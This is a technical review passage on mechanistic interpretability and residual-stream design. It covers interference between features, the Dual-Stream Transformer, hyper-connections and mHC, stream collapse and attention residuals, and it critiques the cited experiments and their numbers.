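### Interpretable units and interference

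Counting unique detectors would not measure interference, even in a comparison of equally wide and deep networks. Bau and colleagues demonstrated why with an experiment on AlexNet, though they ran it to find out whether individual units are more likely to match a concept than other directions in a layer.

Applying a random rotation to the 256 units of the last convolutional layer made each new unit a mixture of the old ones and reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%. The rotated layer still contains the same information, since the next layer can undo the rotation. In the extended study, retraining the later layers on rotated activations gave an accuracy of 51.7%, compared with 51.9% without the rotation.

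A rotation doesn't change the angle between any two features, so every overlap f_i · f_j stays the same, and so does the interference when a later layer reads along a feature's direction. The count can fall by 80% with no change in interference, so the count alone doesn't show how much interference there is.

The experiment also shows that features in AlexNet tend to line up with individual units, probably because a ReLU acts on each unit separately, which gives the network a preferred set of axes. ResNet applies a ReLU even to the sum in its stream, so its stream has preferred axes too. A transformer's stream has no such function acting on its individual dimensions. Applying Network Dissection to those dimensions would probably yield few matches, as in the rotated AlexNet, regardless of how much the layers interfere. The neurons in a transformer's MLP layers are a better counterpart to an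 image network's units, because a nonlinear function acts on each of them too.

A match with a concept is also weak evidence that a unit detects that concept reliably. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection had labeled as object detectors, and found that the units often failed to respond to their object and often responded to others. Network Dissection can also miss meaningful units if their concept is not on its list. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, people found 194 of the 256 units interpretable, but accepted the method's label for only 71% of these.

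### Human tests and newer networks

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, asked people to predict what a unit responds to, which avoided the need for a fixed list of concepts. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, then decided which of two new images activates it more. The researchers collected more than 130,000 answers on 767 units from nine networks, including GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201. For most networks, they chose units from many layers instead of only the last one.

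Participants who saw natural images as examples were right about 80% of the time for every network, compared with 50% for guessing. Zimmermann and colleagues found no practically relevant differences between the networks. This makes it less likely that ResNet's high count in Network Dissection is due to clearer individual units.

However, the test is not well suited to finding polysemantic neurons. If the nine examples for a neuron include both cats and cars, a participant can correctly choose a new picture of a car even though the neuron has no single meaning. The main test also used images with extreme activations, and accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers used less extreme ones.

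A more recent comparison looks at interference itself. Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, studied small image networks that all add their blocks' outputs to a shared stream. They placed different types of blocks into the same overall network and trained each version with and without a function called SoLU:

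SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

SoLU keeps large activations and shrinks small ones, so activations of 4 and 1 become about 3.8 and 0.05. The researchers applied it, followed by normalization, to each block's output just before the addition. They reasoned that a network that depends on many small overlapping signals should then perform worse.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, accuracy fell by almost 50% with MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3 blocks, but by only about 1% with ConvNeXt blocks. Hollard and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the width at which a block detects spatial patterns. ConvNeXt blocks do this at the width of the stream, while MobileNet blocks first expand their input to more channels. If this explanation is right, networks with the same kind of shared stream can depend on interference to very different degrees.

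The loss of accuracy is only an indirect measure, though. Without SoLU, MobileNetV3's features were mostly close to right angles to each other. After training with SoLU, they overlapped more, although SoLU was meant to reduce interference. The large drop in accuracy may therefore partly reflect a poor fit between SoLU and these blocks.

### What the comparison supports

The polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 are the strongest evidence from image networks, because they don't depend on comparing networks of different size or accuracy. They show that removing the shared stream is not enough to give every neuron a single meaning. Removing it from a transformer probably wouldn't give every MLP neuron a single meaning either.

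The other results count against the idea that adding outputs to a shared stream makes recognizable units rare. ResNet has many such units, and people predicted the behavior of its units about as well as that of units in GoogLeNet and DenseNet. But a ResNet block can contain neurons that are easy to interpret and whose outputs interfere with those of other blocks in the stream, and neither test would detect this.

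Researchers could measure such collisions by training networks that have the same blocks and number of layers but either add or append their outputs. The adding networks would need a stream as wide as the final appended one, so that both designs have equal room. Researchers could then record how much one block's output changes what later blocks read from another. If the adding networks learned to keep their outputs apart, engineers could rely on width alone instead of enforcing the separation.

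## The Dual-Stream Transformer: separate places for attention and MLP outputs

The Dual-Stream Transformer is a small language model that keeps the outputs of its attention layers and its MLP layers in two separate vectors. Kerce and Fox (2026) designed it to make each component's role easier to identify. They also measured how much their restrictions reduced prediction accuracy. This effect could not be measured with the older image networks because they differed in too many other ways.

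### How the two streams work

For each token, the model has a token stream x_t and a context stream x_e, both of the full width. The token stream starts as the token's embedding, and only attention layers add to it. The context stream starts at zero, and only MLP layers add to it. Each block works as follows:

1. The model adds the two streams together and normalizes the sum. The attention heads compute their queries and keys from it, which determine where they attend.
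2. The heads take their values, the content that they copy, from the token stream alone.
3. The model adds the heads' output to the token stream.
4. The MLP layer reads the new sum of the two streams, and the model adds its output to the context stream.

After the last block, the output layer reads the sum as well.

Unlike an ordinary transformer, the model also gives each head its own slice of the dimensions, for example 64 out of 512, and normalizes each slice separately. A large write to one slice therefore doesn't shrink what later layers read from the others. It can still shrink everything else in its own slice, including information from the other stream, because the layers mostly normalize the sum of the two streams.

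A second version of the model freezes the token stream, so it stays equal to the embedding throughout. The attention and MLP layers both write to the context stream. This protects the embedding but no longer separates attention outputs from MLP outputs. The advantage is that heads can copy only the original embeddings, so the attention weights show directly which tokens a head's output came from. The model could still form an induction head, because where later heads attend can depend on the copied embeddings in the context stream.

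### Four levels of mixing between heads

Kerce and Fox also restricted how information passes from one head's slice to another. They applied the restrictions to the value and output matrices of attention and to the two matrices of each MLP layer, but always left the query and key matrices unrestricted. The table gives the number of parameters in one matrix for a width of 512 and eight heads.

| Mixing | What the matrix can do | Parameters |
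|---|---|---|
| Identity | Pass every slice on unchanged | 0 |
| Independent | Transform each slice with its own 64 × 64 matrix | 8 × 64² = 32,768 |
| Kronecker | Add up whole slices, with one weight per pair of heads | 8² = 64 |
| Dense | Combine all dimensions freely | 512² = 262,144 |

For example, if two slices contain [1, 2, 3] and [4, 5, 6], Kronecker mixing with weights of 0.5 and 2 gives [8.5, 11, 13.5]. The weights form a small table of how much each head takes from every other. In the trained model, they were close to 1 in the first layers and reached about 3.5 in the last ones.

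The middle two of the four levels can each do something the other can't, so they don't fit Kerce and Fox's description of a hierarchy in which each level can approximate everything before it. Kronecker mixing can move content between slices, unlike an independent matrix, but it can't reverse the order of the numbers within a slice, which an independent matrix can do.

With independent mixing, the heads of one layer can't overwrite each other. But the third head of every layer uses the same slice, so the outputs of successive layers still overlap.

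### The streams meet again when layers read them

When a layer reads the sum of the two streams, attention and MLP outputs with overlapping directions interfere just as they do in an ordinary transformer. If the model concatenated the streams instead, the layer could read a different direction from each and avoid this interference, but its input matrix would have to be twice as large.

The heads' values are the only exception. They come from the token stream alone, which is the only difference between the two-stream model and a single-stream model with the same mixing and normalization. If the heads took their values from the sum too, every layer would read the same total as in a single stream, and the two models would compute the same outputs. Storing the outputs separately therefore doesn't change the computation by itself, and researchers could do it in any transformer by keeping separate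 running totals of the attention and MLP outputs.

The restriction on values, however, changes what the model can compute. In an ordinary transformer, an MLP layer might detect at the word "Tower" that a text is about the Eiffel Tower, and a later head could copy this result to another token. In the two-stream model, the result can influence where heads attend, but heads can't copy it because they only move content from embeddings and earlier attention outputs.

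The split also leaves most of the crowding in the context stream. A model with six blocks and a width of 512 has 3,072 attention outputs and 12,288 MLP neurons, which would be 30 outputs per dimension in a single stream. With two streams, the token stream receives six per dimension and the context stream receives 24. In the frozen version, the context stream receives all 30.

### The cost in prediction accuracy

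Kerce and Fox trained six-block models with roughly 23 to 29 million parameters on school materials for mathematics, science and reading. In the first experiment, they varied the mixing between heads.

| Attention mixing | MLP mixing | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 2.42 |
| Kronecker | Dense | 2.48 |
| Independent | Dense | 2.50 |
| Independent | Independent | 2.62 |

The Dual-Stream Transformer paper recommends Kronecker mixing for attention, which raises the loss by 2.5% and lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 6%. Making everything independent raises the loss by about 8% and lowers that probability by about 18%. Restricting the MLP layers raised the loss more than restricting attention did, so the MLP layers seem to benefit more from combining information across slices.

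However, these percentages don't include how much the two streams themselves hurt performance. Kerce and Fox describe the dense model as equivalent to a standard transformer, but it already has two streams, so its heads can't copy MLP outputs.

A second experiment isolated the effect of splitting the stream, using Kronecker mixing for attention throughout. The loss was 2.58 with a single stream, 2.67 with two streams and 2.66 with a frozen token stream. Splitting the stream raised the loss by about 3.5%, more than the recommended mixing did. If the increases from splitting and mixing add up, the recommended model's loss is about 6% higher than an ordinary transformer's, and the fully independent model's is about 12% higher. These estimates are rough because the second experiment used a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens instead of 4,000 and trained for one pass over the data instead of three. Separate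 storage alone changes nothing, so the 3.5% increase comes from preventing heads from copying MLP outputs. We can infer little from it about how much the loss would rise if the layers' outputs had truly separate dimensions.

A companion paper, *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence* (Kerce and Fox, 2026), includes a more direct comparison with an ordinary transformer, using four models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The loss was 1.811 for the ordinary transformer, 1.840 (1.6% higher) with the token stream frozen, 1.906 (5.2% higher) with attention also made independent, and 2.102 (16% higher) with the MLP layers made independent too. The models also shrank from 22.2 to 13.4 million parameters, which probably explains part of the increase.

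The exact figures may be unreliable. The main text of *The Dual-Stream Transformer* reports the four mixing results for the version in which attention updates the token stream, but the appendix reports the same four numbers for the frozen version. With Kronecker mixing, six heads, 4,000 tokens and three passes over the data, the loss is 2.48 in one table and 2.84 in another. This unexplained gap is six times the reported increase in loss from Kronecker mixing. The tables also give only one result per configuration, so a difference as small as the 0.02 between Kronecker and independent attention could be due to chance.

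### Removing one stream

Kerce and Fox removed each stream in turn from a trained model to test whether the two have different functions. Removing the token stream raised the loss from 2.85 to 3.89 (36%), while removing the context stream raised it to 3.12 (9.5%). They conclude that the token stream carries the essential information and the context stream refines it.

The first result is hard to interpret because the token stream contains the embeddings as well as the attention outputs. The context stream starts at zero and gets information about the text only through the token stream. If the researchers had removed the token stream from the first layer on, the model would have had no information about the text, and its loss would almost certainly have been well above 3.89. They therefore probably removed it late, perhaps just before the output layer. In that case, the 9.5% for the context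 stream also measures only its direct effect on the prediction, not its influence on where the heads attend.

In another test, they replaced the token stream with the embeddings of random tokens. The loss was 3.65, lower than the loss with nothing in the stream's place, although the paper's text describes the random embeddings as more harmful.

These tests show that each stream contains information the trained model needs. They don't show that separating the streams reduces interference compared with an ordinary transformer, because any two parts of a crowded stream could pass the same tests.

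### Whether the heads are easier to interpret

Kerce and Fox acknowledge that their architecture does not directly address superposition. They looked mainly at where the heads attend, and did not measure how much the layers' outputs overlap or whether circuits are easier to find.

One measure, head specialization, is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the attention patterns of different heads. With Kronecker mixing, it rose from 0.42 with four heads to 0.85 with 16, and the loss fell slightly. But the comparison didn't include an ordinary transformer, in which specialization might also rise with the number of heads. Even heads that attend to different tokens can write along overlapping directions.

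Kerce and Fox also multiplied the attention scores by up to 16, which makes each head attend almost entirely to one token. The loss rose by 20% with dense mixing, 16% with Kronecker mixing and 27% with independent attention. They take the models' tolerance of this change as a sign that the models have learned discrete algorithms. The separation of heads can't be the reason for this tolerance, since the dense model tolerated the change better than the one with independent heads.

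In the companion paper, Kerce and Fox compare the heads with those of an ordinary transformer by measuring how often each head attends most strongly to the word a pronoun refers to. The best head in the model with a frozen stream and independent attention did so in 48.3% of cases, and the best head in the ordinary transformer in 46.9%, a negligible difference with only 29 test cases. The separated model had more heads above 30% (12 compared with seven), and its best heads were close together in the middle and later layers, which could make them easier to find. The model with a frozen stream but dense attention showed no such specialization, so the independent heads appear to matter more than the separate streams.

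Another experiment tested whether researchers could switch off one function without damaging another. In "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it", the word "it" should refer to the key. Kerce and Fox silenced the heads that were most sensitive to word order, then measured how much more attention the remaining model gave to the key than to the box. The effect size was smaller in the separated model (0.16) than in the ordinary transformer (0.30), but the fully independent model, which has the strictest separation, had the worst result (0.67). (The paper's abstract attributes this 0.67 to "entangled baselines".) The separated model also gave the key only slightly more attention than the box before the heads were silenced. That difference fell from 0.0058 to 0.0008, a loss of 86%, so the small effect size does not show that the model could still interpret the sentence correctly.

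### Redundant heads and steering

Two follow-up papers come closer to measuring how easily researchers can understand and control these models. *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision* (Kerce, 2026) studies the "Hydra effect", in which other components compensate when researchers remove one. Removing an important head may therefore change very little, which makes circuits harder to find. Kerce attributes the effect partly to the shared residual stream, which lets later components make up for missing outputs.

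Kerce trained two models with frozen token streams. One learned to predict the next token only after the last layer, as usual. The other also learned to predict it from the stream after every layer. On 50 pronoun questions that require general knowledge, silencing two heads in the first model changed the probability of the correct answer by an average of only 0.05 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.63, so the separated stream had not made the model sensitive to the loss of these heads. In the model with the extra training signal, the average change was 1.15 points, with a standard deviation of 6.32.

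Kerce reports that the average effect was 23 times as large in the second model, but the confidence intervals of both averages include zero. The tenfold difference in spread is more informative, because it suggests that some of the second model's answers depended on these heads. Neither model was an ordinary transformer, so separation may have reduced redundancy somewhat. Both models also had frozen token streams, so their attention and MLP layers still shared the context stream.

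The other follow-up found a clearer benefit from separation. *Stream separation improves Bregman conditioning in transformers* (Kerce, 2026) compared models of equal size with and without separate streams, and with and without the extra training signal. It examined how well researchers can steer a model by adding a vector to one of its middle layers. Precise steering requires many independent directions that affect the predictions in different ways. With only a few, a change meant to promote one word also promotes unrelated ones.

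In the ordinary transformer, the effective number of such directions in the middle layers was as low as eight out of 516. Separating the streams raised it by up to 22, even without the extra training signal, which had a smaller effect than separation. Because the models were the same size, this is the best-controlled evidence that separation makes a model easier to work with. But the measure describes how the stream relates to the output vocabulary, not whether one layer's output disturbs what another layer reads.

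### Other ways to divide the work

*Prototype Transformer* divides the work inside a language model differently. It replaces attention with a set of learned vectors, each of which forms a channel that collects information from the text. Some channels came to represent nameable concepts, such as "woman". Because the design replaces only attention, the channels separate the routes information takes between tokens rather than the outputs of different layers.

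In an ordinary transformer, the vector at each token has to help predict the next token and store information that later tokens will need. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, separated these two tasks by inserting an extra position after every token. The original position stores information for later, while the extra one makes the prediction. The model discards the extra position's stored information after 64 further tokens.

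With this separation, validation loss was 0.042 nats lower than an ordinary transformer's at 53 million parameters and 0.068 nats lower at 1.7 billion. However, the extra positions also give the model more computation, and each training step takes up to twice as long. Monea and colleagues therefore trained a control model that had the same extra positions but used one position of each pair for both tasks. It achieved 50–70% of the improvement, and the remaining 0.02 nats or so can be credited to the separation.

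The result shows that separation doesn't have to make predictions worse. Kerce and Fox removed a route that ordinary transformers use, while Monea and colleagues added vectors and let attention connect them. But in Monea and colleagues' model, all layers still add their outputs to a single stream within each position, so the design doesn't reduce the overlap between layers. They didn't test whether their model is easier to interpret.

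Another approach keeps the single stream and tries to separate its contents through training. *ORION* (2026) tested this with transformers that learn to compute step by step. The researchers had predicted that computing and producing the answer in the same stream makes models fail on unfamiliar problems, and that training on the exact intermediate states would move the two functions into separate subspaces. Their measurements did not support this. The representation used more dimensions after training, not fewer, and removing the subspace that supposedly held the computation reduced accuracy no more than removing a random one of the same size. Any benefit from the training therefore did not come from separating the two functions, though the training did make the model's internal state change in smaller, more regular steps.

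## Hyper-connections: several streams in place of one

Hyper-connections give a transformer several parallel residual streams, usually four, and let it learn how each layer reads from them, writes to them and mixes them. Some of the largest language models now use this design. Its inventors aimed to make training more stable and improve performance, not to make models easier to interpret.

### How a layer reads, writes and mixes

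*Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) addresses a trade-off in ordinary transformers. If the model normalizes the input of each layer, training signals reach the early layers easily, but the states of deeper layers become so similar that additional layers contribute little. If it normalizes after each addition, the states stay more distinct, but the training signals weaken on their way back. Both designs fix in advance how much a layer's output counts relative to the existing stream, whereas hyper-connections let the network learn this.

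Their model starts with n copies of a token's embedding, each of the full width d. At every attention or MLP layer, it does three things:

- It reads by multiplying each stream by a weight and adding up the results, which gives the layer one input vector of width d.
- It mixes the streams by replacing each one with a weighted sum of all of them.
- It writes by adding the layer's output to each stream, multiplied by that stream's write weight.

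If x_s is stream s, p_s and q_s are its read and write weights, and A is the n × n mixing matrix, the new stream is

x_s′ = Σ_t A_st x_t + q_s F(Σ_t p_t x_t).

After the last layer, the model adds up all the streams to make its prediction. In the version that worked best, the model computes part of each weight from the current streams, so the weights differ from token to token. With four streams, a layer needs only 4 read weights, 4 write weights and 16 mixing weights. The attention and MLP layers keep their old width, so the model needs hardly any extra computation.

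### An example with two streams

Suppose there are two streams of width 2, x₁ = [4, 0] and x₂ = [0, 2]. With read weights of 0.75 and 0.5, the layer receives

0.75 × [4, 0] + 0.5 × [0, 2] = [3, 1].

The mixing matrix has 0.9 on its diagonal and 0.1 elsewhere, so each stream keeps 90% of its contents and adds 10% of the other's. This turns the streams into [3.6, 0.2] and [0.4, 1.8]. If the layer's output is [1, 2] and the write weights are 1.5 and 0.5, the new streams are [5.1, 3.2] and [0.9, 2.8].

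The layer never sees the two streams side by side. It receives [3, 1] and can't tell which part came from which stream.

### Why mHC restricts the mixing matrix

In the original design, the mixing matrices can contain any numbers, and their effects multiply from layer to layer. If each matrix enlarges the streams by 10%, 60 layers enlarge them about 300-fold. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in a model with 27 billion parameters. The combined mixing matrices amplified signals up to about 3,000-fold, and the loss suddenly rose after about 12,000 training steps.

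Xie and colleagues at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek solved this with manifold-constrained hyper-connections, or mHC. They require the mixing matrix to be doubly stochastic, meaning it has no negative entries and each row and column adds up to 1. Because the rows add up to 1, each new stream is a weighted average of the old ones. Because the columns do too, mixing doesn't change the sum of the streams, which in the example is [4, 2] both before and after.

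A doubly stochastic matrix can't increase the overall size of the streams, and the product of two such matrices is also doubly stochastic, so this holds at any depth. Xie and colleagues wanted the streams to exchange information, so they didn't use the identity matrix, which would be just as stable but leaves every stream as it is. To get a suitable matrix, the model makes all entries positive and then rescales the rows and columns in turn, 20 times. The result is only approximately doubly stochastic, and the largest amplification in the 27-billion-parameter model was about 1.6.

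The constraint has the side effect that mixing can make the streams more alike. If each of two streams takes a share m from the other, their sum stays the same, but their difference is multiplied by 1 − 2m. In the example, the difference shrinks from [4, −2] to [3.2, −1.6], which is 80% of its size. After 24 such steps, less than 0.5% of it would remain, unless the layers kept writing new differences. *oHC* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves the general case, that doubly stochastic mixing can shrink the streams only by making them more alike.

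### Gains and use in large models

Zhu and colleagues trained models with about one billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The validation loss was 2.811 with ordinary residual connections, 2.802 with two streams, 2.781 with four and 2.778 with eight. Learned weights on a single stream gave 2.819, slightly worse than the ordinary model, so the improvement depends on having more than one stream.

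At 27 billion parameters, mHC with four streams lowered the training loss by 0.021 nats compared with a single stream and increased training time by 6.7%. It also improved scores on all eight of the benchmarks Xie and colleagues used. The table shows five of these scores, in percent.

| Benchmark | One stream | Hyper-connections | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
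| DROP (reading comprehension) | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |

DeepSeek adopted mHC for its V4 models, and its report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says the constraint is meant to keep signals stable across layers. Other companies use simpler versions. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tencent's Hy4-preview has four streams but fixes the mixing matrix to the identity, and that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next reads from four branches through learned gates.

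### More room, but one sum at a time

Four streams store four times as many numbers per token as one. Each layer still reads a single weighted sum of the streams, as in the Dual-Stream Transformer, so whether the extra streams reduce interference depends on the weights.

A layer writes the same vector to every stream and changes only its strength. Each stream is therefore a sum of the same outputs with different weights. If output v_i is present in stream s with weight c_si, a later layer receives

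Σ_i (Σ_s p_s c_si) v_i.

In an ordinary transformer, the number in parentheses is 1 for every output. Hyper-connections let it take other values, including zero. If one output is only in stream 1 and another only in stream 2, a layer that reads only stream 1 picks up nothing from the second output, however much their directions overlap. But a layer that needs both outputs has to add them together, and then they interfere if their directions overlap.

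The earlier formula for random directions gives a rough estimate of the possible benefit. Suppose 50 active features are spread evenly over four streams of width 768. A layer that reads all streams equally has a typical error of 0.25, the same as with one stream. The error falls to 0.18 if the layer reads two streams equally, and to 0.12 if it reads only one. Hyper-connections can therefore reduce interference between layers, but only if layers write to different streams and later layers read selectively. They can't reduce the overlap among features within one layer's output, because they apply each weight to the whole output.

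*xHC* (2026) comes closer to giving layers their own streams, since each layer updates only some of the streams but can read all of them. The purpose was to make using more streams practical. A learned router selects which streams each layer updates, so different layers can still update the same ones.

### Stream collapse

The basic design doesn't give the streams different roles. They start as identical copies, and swapping two of them along with their weights leaves the model's behavior unchanged. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) examines what roles the streams acquire in training. Its main model has 12 blocks, 120 million parameters and four streams, and uses a version of mHC with less overhead.

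One stream came to supply most of what the layers read and receive most of what they wrote, and in the deeper layers its vectors were much longer than those of the other streams. Alimaskina and colleagues suggest that a small early advantage reinforces itself. When a stream receives more output, its vectors grow longer, so it contributes more to what later layers read, and training then favors it further. Models with two, eight and 16 streams also used them unevenly, though the imbalance was weaker with 16.

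Alimaskina and colleagues also used sparse crosscoders to examine where the model stores its features. A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but reconstructs several sets of activations at once, in this case the four streams. It has one shared list of features and, for each feature, a separate direction in every stream. If a feature's direction is long in stream 2 and close to zero in the others, the feature is mainly in stream 2. The researchers assigned each feature to the stream with the longest direction. In the earliest layers, most features belonged to one stream, and from layer 4 on, most belonged to the stream that also dominated reading and writing. This evidence is not entirely independent, because a stream with longer vectors needs longer directions to reconstruct them.

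Mixing mattered little after the first layers. When the researchers trained the model with most mixing matrices fixed to the identity, leaving only every sixth one free, its perplexity fell from 26.22 to 25.93. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so this is an improvement of about 0.011 nats. The final losses of five runs with different random seeds spanned only about 0.003 nats, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the same change did not help a model three times as large, which went from 24.51 to 24.54, and it made the medium model with the original form of mHC slightly worse, from 26.44 to 26.72.

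To reduce the collapse, Alimaskina and colleagues made the streams slightly different from the start by multiplying each copy of the embedding by its own learned list of scaling factors, all initially close to 1. The streams' lengths became much more even, and the medium model's perplexity fell from 26.22 to 25.65, so the original model had left some of its capacity unused. They didn't measure whether using the streams more evenly also reduced interference.

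### Removing streams and restoring them

A long stream is not necessarily an important one. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, tested importance directly in an mHC model with 781 million parameters and four streams. They set two streams to zero at one layer and measured how far the model's predictions moved, using the KL divergence. Then they restored one of the two and calculated

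recovery = 1 − (divergence with one stream restored) / (divergence with both removed).

Peng and colleagues fixed the mixing matrices at their values from the undisturbed model, so that the model couldn't compensate by changing them. Averaged over layers, restoring one stream undid between 58% and 84% of the damage, depending on the pair. For streams 0 and 2, restoring either one worked well (81% and 75%). The gap was larger for streams 1 and 3, where restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the damage and restoring stream 1 undid 67%. They found no pair in which the model needed both streams.

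They interpret the high recovery for streams 0 and 2 as redundancy, which is plausible, but the percentages overstate it. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change. If two streams push the predictions equally far in the same direction, restoring one halves the change and leaves a quarter of the divergence, so the recovery is 75% even though neither stream can replace the other. This calculation is only rough here, because removing whole streams is a large change, but it suggests the streams carry similar content without being complete backups for each other.

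Both studies found that training doesn't divide the work cleanly between streams, but they differ on how uneven the division is. In Peng and colleagues' model, restoring even the least effective stream undid more than half of the damage. If one stream had held nearly everything, restoring its partner would have undone almost none. The studies used different models, training data and measures, so it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement. Peng and colleagues' model was also weak for its size, and recalled only 65 of the 21,919 facts considered as test questions.

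### How a much larger model uses its streams

Zhao and colleagues studied DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and four streams. At each of its 86 attention and MLP layers, they calculated an effective number of streams from the shares w_s of the total read or write weight:

effective number = 1 / Σ w_s².

Equal shares across the four streams give 4, and shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 1.9. The average was 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing, so a typical layer reads mainly from about two streams and writes mainly to about two.

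Unlike in the small models, no stream dominated throughout. In the first 22 blocks, streams 0 and 1 had the largest read weight at 32 of 44 layers. In the remaining 21 blocks, streams 2 and 3 had the largest at 36 of 42 layers. This is some of the best evidence that a trained model divides its streams by depth, which would let late layers avoid part of what early layers wrote.

However, the division is far from complete. The streams' average cosine similarity was about 0.40 after the first block, many times higher than that of unrelated vectors of the same width. The layers also needed the streams with smaller weights. When Zhao and colleagues let each layer use only its three largest weights for reading or for writing, perplexity rose by at most 2.7%, but with only two it rose by 12% to 14%. Limiting writes to two streams also lowered the score on the school mathematics test from 96% to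 58%.

The streams exchanged information mainly in the first half of the model. Replacing the early mixing matrices with the identity raised perplexity by 41%, while replacing the late ones raised it by 1.9%. In the second half, a layer's output therefore mostly stays in the streams that received it.

### Whether the streams need to mix

The 41% shows that the finished model depends on early mixing, but a model trained without it might not have needed it. Xie and colleagues had reported that mixing was the most useful part of hyper-connections, responsible for 0.022 of the 0.027 nats by which the loss fell. But they added learned mixing first, then read weights and finally write weights, so they never measured what reading and writing could achieve without mixing.

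Later comparisons suggest that they can achieve about as much. Guo and colleagues trained four language models with 3.9 billion parameters that differed only in the mixing matrix, and measured their prediction error in bits per byte, averaged over 16 benchmarks.

| Design | Similarity between streams | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| One stream | – | 1.092 |
| mHC | 0.81 | 1.080 |
| Four streams without mixing | 0.66 | 1.072 |
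| Four streams with rotation | 0.18 | 1.053 |

The model without mixing did slightly better than mHC, though the difference could be due to chance. Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues found the same tendency in *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026), when they added streams to a finished model and trained only the new weights. Removing the mixing lowered the test loss from 1.35 to 1.33 with four streams and from 1.32 to 1.27 with 16.

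These results are encouraging for keeping layers' outputs apart. Without mixing between streams, an output stays in the stream the model wrote it to, and the model seems to perform as well or nearly as well.

Guo and colleagues propose rotation, which preserves the overall size of the streams but allows negative weights. It gave the best predictions and the least similar streams. However, streams with low similarity can still contain the same outputs. For example, if two outputs v₁ and v₂ are equally long and at right angles, the streams v₁ + v₂ and v₁ − v₂ have a similarity of zero, yet each contains both outputs. Guo and colleagues note that their mHC model started with the strongest possible mixing, which may be why its streams became so alike.

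### Streams with different training objectives

Researchers can also deliberately train the streams to take on different roles. In *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026) trained document-search models on two objectives, matching the words in a query and matching its meaning. In the specialized models, each objective used its own half of the streams at the end of the network, while in the control models both objectives used the average of all streams.

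Specialization improved the ranking of search results. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the average score over 13 datasets rose from 0.431 to 0.449 with two streams and from 0.441 to 0.453 with four. The gains were similar in a larger model. The improvement remained after the researchers retrained the four-stream models without mixing the streams, so it came from how the layers read from and wrote to them.

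For most of the network, however, the specialized and control models behaved alike, and the streams separated only in the last few layers. In the four-stream model, the similarity between streams with different objectives fell to about 0.26, while streams with the same objective stayed almost identical, at 0.99. The model therefore had little more than two distinct streams. Even in these layers, the MLPs read mainly from the word-matching streams and wrote mainly to the meaning streams, so neither group worked in isolation.

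This arrangement probably reduces interference between the two objectives at the output, since they no longer have to share a vector. Part of the gain may come simply from giving each objective its own final vector, which the control models lacked. The method doesn't keep the outputs of different layers apart, and most layers still use the same streams for both tasks. Labeling the streams by purpose would mean little before the last few layers.

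### Attention residuals

In attention residuals, which the team behind the Kimi models developed, a layer chooses among the outputs of earlier layers instead of receiving their fixed sum. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula. If v_0 is the embedding and v_1, v_2 and so on are the layers' outputs, layer l receives

h_l = Σ_i α_li v_i, with α_li = softmax_i(u_l · norm(v_i)).

Each layer learns one vector u_l that determines which earlier outputs it draws on most. The model compares this vector with every earlier output and converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 0 and 0 give weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The weights vary by token because the outputs do. The model normalizes the outputs before scoring them so that their length doesn't affect the scores, and an early output can receive a large weight even if later ones are longer.

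This gives layers much finer control than four streams do, because every earlier output has its own weight. In the earlier example, 50 active features were spread over the embedding and 24 layer outputs, with two in each. A layer that attends to only one output has a typical error of 0.04, as low as with fully separate dimensions. The error rises to 0.11 if the layer attends equally to five outputs, and returns to 0.25 if it attends equally to all 25. Attention residuals can remove interference from outputs that a layer doesn't need. They don't help when a layer needs a single feature from each of many outputs, because each weight applies to a whole vector.

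The main drawback is storage, since the full version has to keep every earlier output at full width, according to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026). Large models therefore usually group the layers. The model adds up the outputs within each group, and later layers select from these sums. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with 80 billion parameters that puts eight attention and MLP layers in each group. The outputs within a group overlap in one vector of fixed width, as in an ordinary stream, so grouping brings back part of the interference.

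*Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* compares the designs in language models with 28 billion parameters. The average score on 12 benchmarks was 44.6% with ordinary residual connections, 47.4% with mHC and 49.4% with attention residuals in groups. In a 10-billion-parameter model, adding mHC to attention residuals lowered the loss by only a further 0.006, so their benefits largely overlap. The paper's own design lets each layer make several choices at once. Its loss was 1.843 when every output was kept separate and 1.847 with groups of four, so complete separation apparently improves predictions little. None of these experiments measured interference, and the better scores could also come from easier training or better access to early outputs.

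### Using interpretability tools on these models

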